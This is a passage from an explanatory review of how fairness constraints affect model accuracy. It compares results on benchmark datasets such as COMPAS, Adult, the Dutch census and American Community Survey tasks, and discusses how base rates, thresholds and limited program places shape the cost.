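Tuning may also have increased the accuracy losses. Van der Linden and colleagues chose the size of each tree on validation data, considering only sizes that met the fairness limit on average on that data. When a larger tree narrowly failed, they had to use a smaller one, even if the larger tree met the limit in training.

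### Which figure predicts the cost

Zhao and Gordon proved that base rates set a minimum for the two groups' combined error under parity, but the base-rate gap is a poor guide to the cost in this table. The gap on the Dutch census is three times the gap on COMPAS, yet the apparent cost is about half as large. Communities and Crime also has a wider gap than COMPAS, but it shows no cost on the training data. A model that predicts the same label for nearly every community has little disparity to remove, and such a model can be accurate on this dataset because almost 94% of the communities have a positive label. The best tree is only slightly more accurate than predicting a positive label for all of them.

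The unconstrained disparity is more useful because if it is below the tolerance, the cost on the training data is zero by definition. The three datasets with substantial accuracy losses are all large and have disparities of 14 to 18 points. All the others except Ricci have disparities of 1 to 6 points.

However, disparity does not predict the order among those three either. Adult has the highest disparity, but its trees lost the least accuracy, about 0.2 points for each point of disparity above the limit, against 0.4 on the Dutch census and 0.7 on COMPAS. One likely reason COMPAS trees lost the most is that they have only nine yes-or-no features to split on, against 17 for Adult and 58 for the Dutch census. A tree with fewer features has fewer ways to single out people whose outcomes are uncertain, so it has to change the prediction for larger and more mixed groups.

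A fairness limit can lower a model's accuracy by at most the model's gain over the majority rule, because that rule has no disparity and is always available. On KDD census income, no fairness limit can lower a well-trained tree's training accuracy by more than half a point. This maximum is small because the tree improves so little on the majority rule, so it is not evidence that the tree is good.

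Van der Linden and colleagues left out two further datasets, Diabetes and Law School, because the best three-level tree for each was identical or almost identical to the majority rule. Including them would have raised the number of datasets with an accuracy cost of about zero at this tolerance from six of 12 to eight of 14. The average cost across datasets therefore depends heavily on how many of them contain nothing for a small tree to learn.

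### Six datasets with regression models

Berk and colleagues (2017) compared six datasets using linear and logistic regression. They varied the weight of a fairness penalty and used tenfold cross-validation to measure the Price of Fairness, the ratio of the error with a limit on unfairness to the error without one. Under their group fairness penalty, a pair of people whose predictions favour one group can offset a pair that favours the other, while the individual fairness penalty counts each pair's difference separately.

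| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Price as the limit tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Violent crime within two years | Race | Rises mildly |
| Sentencing | Length of sentence | Sex | Rises mildly |
| Communities and Crime | Rate of violent crime | Race | Rises steadily |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | Sex | Rises steadily |
| Default | Missed credit card payments | Sex | Rises much more for group than for individual fairness |
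| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | For individual fairness, lower with one shared model than with two |

Fairness constraints reduce accuracy on COMPAS only slightly in this comparison, but substantially in the one with trees. The different labels may explain much of the conflict. Berk and colleagues predicted violent crime, and the DPF results for violent crime also show almost no accuracy loss. A constant prediction satisfies all of their fairness penalties, so the constrained model's error can never exceed the constant's. Because violent reoffending is rare and hard to predict, the constant's error is close to the unconstrained model's. Researchers who report an accuracy loss on COMPAS should therefore state which crimes the label covers.

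The shape of the curves also differed. On Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing, each further improvement in individual fairness reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount. On COMPAS and Default, the first improvements reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but the loss from further improvements rose steeply. The ranking of two datasets by accuracy loss can therefore change with the tolerance, even if the models and measures stay the same.

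Berk and colleagues expected separate models for the two groups to reduce the cost, but on most datasets the cost barely fell. In the earlier lender example, access to group membership had reduced the cost of exact parity from 11.0 points to 2.7. Berk and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting. Separate models have more freedom, so cross-validation chose stronger limits on their coefficients, which removed most of their advantage on unseen data. Law School was an exception, where the cost of group fairness was much higher when both sexes shared one model.

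Their results for Communities and Crime need particular caution. They say they grouped communities by whether the percentage of Black residents exceeds that of every other race, but the columns they list for this comparison, such as blackPerCap and whitePerCap, contain income per person according to the dataset's documentation. If they listed the right columns, the smaller group consists of the 227 communities where Black residents have a higher average income than residents of any other race. The DPF experiments divided the same 1,994 communities into groups of 1,024 and 970.

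### Experiments that vary the base rates

Synthetic data can isolate the effect of base rates, which a comparison of 12 datasets cannot do because the datasets differ in many ways at once. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) kept the minority group's base rate at 50% and moved the majority's from 0% to 100%, with 60,000 records at each step. The further apart the base rates were, the more often the predictions of a model trained under equalized odds differed from those of the best possible classifier.

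The training data in this experiment also underrepresented part of the minority group. Without that bias, the best classifier would have satisfied equalized odds whatever the base rates were. The result therefore shows how base rates and biased data interact, not that enforcing equalized odds reduces accuracy because of a base-rate gap alone.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) varied the base-rate gap in Adult and measured how much precision fell when a fixed share of people received a positive prediction. A smaller gap led to a smaller loss, averaged over all shares. The loss also depends on the share itself, which is easiest to see with a perfect predictor. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 30% and 10%, and a programme must select the same percentage of each:

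| Share of people selected | Precision without parity | Precision with parity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 15% | 100% | 83% | 17 points |
| 20% | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 25% | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

With 5% selected, both groups have enough people with a positive label to fill their places. With 40% selected, the programme reaches everyone with a positive label in either case. The loss occurs only when the share selected lies between the two base rates, because the programme then runs out of people with a positive label in one group while still rejecting some in the other. The same base-rate gap can therefore lead to a loss of 25 points or no loss at all.

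### Income thresholds and US states

A similar experiment is possible with real data when the label is set by applying a threshold to a number. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the census records behind Adult, including each person's exact income. They then varied the threshold for a "high" income from $6,000 to about $70,000, keeping the people and their features the same, and at each threshold trained gradient boosted trees and applied three fairness methods.

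Demographic parity and equal opportunity both reduce accuracy considerably more when the income threshold is near $25,000 than when it is near $50,000, the threshold in Adult. The median income in the 1994 data was $26,000, and 24% of people earned more than $50,000, including 12% of Black people and 11% of women. At that threshold, a model can be right about most members of both groups by predicting a low income. Logistic regression on Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women.

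Parity therefore appears to reduce accuracy less on Adult than it would with a more typical threshold. The experiment does not show that the base-rate gap alone causes this difference, because moving the threshold also changes the share of positive labels and the difficulty of the prediction.

Ding and colleagues also built new datasets from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. Their five prediction tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and travel time to work, for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. On the income task, they trained a separate model in each state and gave each racial group its own threshold to achieve parity. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by close to 5 in others.

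The features, label, method and fairness measure were the same everywhere, so this range comes from differences between the populations and from sampling chance. It is wider than the difference between Adult and the Dutch census in the DPF results. A lender in one state could be badly wrong if it relied on the accuracy loss measured in another. A model that satisfies parity in one state can also violate it in another. The results were more stable over time. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its disparity hardly changed.

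The choice between a national model and state models gives a practical example of mismatched baselines:

| | One national model | Separate state models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a constraint | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy with parity | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Disparity without a constraint | 0.177 | 0.169 |
| Disparity with parity | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Requiring parity lowers accuracy by 2.5 points with the national model and by 2.6 points with the state models. Comparing the fair state models with the unconstrained national model would give a drop of 1.5 points, and comparing the fair national model with the unconstrained state models would give a drop of 3.6.

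A third method in the same experiment, which changes the representation of the data before training, reduced the national model's accuracy by 3.0 points but lowered its disparity only from 0.177 to 0.166. Separate thresholds removed almost all of the disparity with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Four public policy projects with almost no loss

The strongest evidence for cheap fairness comes from programmes that choose a limited number of people or cases to help. Rodolfa and colleagues studied four of them in 2020, including the mental health programme in Johnson County:

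| Project | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| San Jose, California | Serious housing violation | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| El Salvador | Student drops out | 25% | 10,000 | Students old for their grade against others |
| DonorsChoose, a school charity | Classroom project goes unfunded | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

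The first three were real projects with government agencies. For the fourth, the researchers invented a programme around public data. They trained many kinds of model on past records, ranked the candidates by risk and selected the top of the list. They then gave each group its own cut-off to equalise recall (the true positive rate), while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs on one period and tested them on a later one, as an agency would have to.

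Before the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment reduced the disparities substantially, while precision changed by less than one percentage point in every project. In an initial test on Johnson County, the average change in precision over all models was −0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

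None of the four differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. Each test used only five to ten time periods, so it cannot prove that the loss is zero. The one-point limit on the loss is more informative than these tests. In El Salvador, losing one point of precision would mean 100 fewer future dropouts among the 10,000 students selected.

### What made the loss so small

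When the number of places is fixed, replacing one person with another reduces the expected number of correct selections only by the difference between their probabilities of returning to jail. Suppose Johnson County replaces 40 people at the bottom of its list, who each have a 50% chance of returning to jail, with 40 people from another group who each have a 45% chance. On average, the programme would reach two fewer people who return to jail, and precision would fall by 0.4 percentage points. If the replacements each had only a 20% chance, it would reach 12 fewer, and precision would fall by 2.4 percentage points.

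Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesise that the first case is common when places are scarce, because the cut-off is then high on the list, where many people just above and just below it have positive labels, so small shifts in the cut-off are enough. They expect larger losses in programmes with more places, and wherever the features predict the outcome much less well in one group. In Johnson County, however, they found essentially the same precision with and without the adjustment at every list length they tried.

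Scarce places also make small differences in recall look large when they are expressed as ratios. El Salvador's yearly data cover about 300,000 students, of whom roughly 75,000 drop out. If half of the 10,000 selected students are future dropouts, which is about the precision the models achieved, the programme reaches 6.7% of all dropouts. If dropouts were split evenly between two groups and one group had 2.5 times the recall of the other, the two rates would be 9.5% and 3.8%. The gap is less than 6 points, which a tolerance of 0.05 would almost allow. Closing it requires changing few decisions compared with closing a gap of the same ratio at a lender that approves half its applicants.

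The result may also hold for demographic parity when the programme selects a smaller share of people than the lower of the two groups' base rates, as in the first row of the perfect-predictor table. El Salvador's programme selects about 3% of students, and the overall dropout rate is 25%. But a real model also has to find enough likely dropouts in both groups, and Rodolfa and colleagues did not test parity. Their finding gives a lender or court little reason to expect the same result if its share of positive decisions falls between the groups' base rates.

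It carries over even less directly to small trees. The models could use hundreds or thousands of features, 3,465 of them in Johnson County, and the candidates included forests of up to 5,000 trees. Such models produce finely graded scores, so the agency can move a cut-off past 40 people. A small tree gives everyone in a leaf the same score, so the agency could only switch whole leaves or choose people within a leaf by lottery. The adjustment also requires a separate cut-off for each group, so an organisation with a group-blind rule could not use it.

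### Old benchmarks and newer collections

By 2021, Ding and colleagues had counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the Adult dataset. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still tests its theory on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank. It finds that existing fairness methods mostly move unfairness from one measure to another. Reporting only the accuracy lost to parity can therefore miss an increase in the gap in error rates between groups.

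Recent papers have started to use the new census data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses the newer income task alongside Adult and COMPAS, and sets the high-income threshold at the median, about $38,000, to avoid the imbalanced labels of Adult. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from the 2018 survey and mainly reports averages across them. Averages are useful for ranking methods, but they would hide a range like the one Ding and colleagues found between states.

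The broadest recent comparison is by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*. They paired 44 datasets with different sensitive attributes, which gave 136 combinations. On each, they ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression with five random splits, for 5,440 models in total. Many of the methods changed accuracy and fairness by no more than 0.01. When fairness improved, predictive performance often fell. No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably across datasets.

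Simson and colleagues then asked which properties of a dataset predict how much a method changes the equalized odds gap. How well the other features predict the sensitive attribute mattered for all seven methods, while base-rate differences were important for some and negligible for others. This fits the theory that accuracy loss depends on whether the same features predict both the label and the group. It is weaker evidence about the size of that loss, because the analysis predicts only the change in fairness.

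The collection's 44 datasets are also less varied than their number suggests. Nearly 60% come from the United States, and some are versions of one another. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses 36 of the 44, and 11 of those 36 are versions of Bank, COMPAS or German Credit. Counting each version as a separate confirmation would overstate the evidence.

In September 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested threshold corrections on data from seven sources, covering areas such as loans, health care and education. For models with an initial parity disparity above 0.2, the correction reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases, or 13 of 14 when counting only groups of at least 30 people. For models with an initial disparity below 0.05, it increased the disparity in three of four cases. Correcting a model that is already close to parity may therefore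 reduce its accuracy without making it fairer.

Its accuracy losses were not larger on datasets with larger initial disparities. On a health survey with disparities of only 0.07 to 0.09, accuracy fell by 7.1 to 13.3 points. On COMPAS and the census income task, where the disparities were several times larger, it fell by at most 3.5 points. The main reason is probably that the correction maximised balanced accuracy, while the original models used an ordinary cut-off of one half. This switch alone changes many predictions when one label is rare, but few when the labels are more evenly split, as on COMPAS.

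Results on the Law School dataset vary widely. Small trees had no accuracy advantage to lose because they could not beat always predicting the majority class. In the 2017 regression models, the accuracy loss grew steadily as the fairness limit tightened. The 2026 losses in the first section, from 1.0 point for a random forest to 15.9 for gradient boosting, also come from Law School. The forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so the switch to balanced accuracy probably moved its cut-offs very little.
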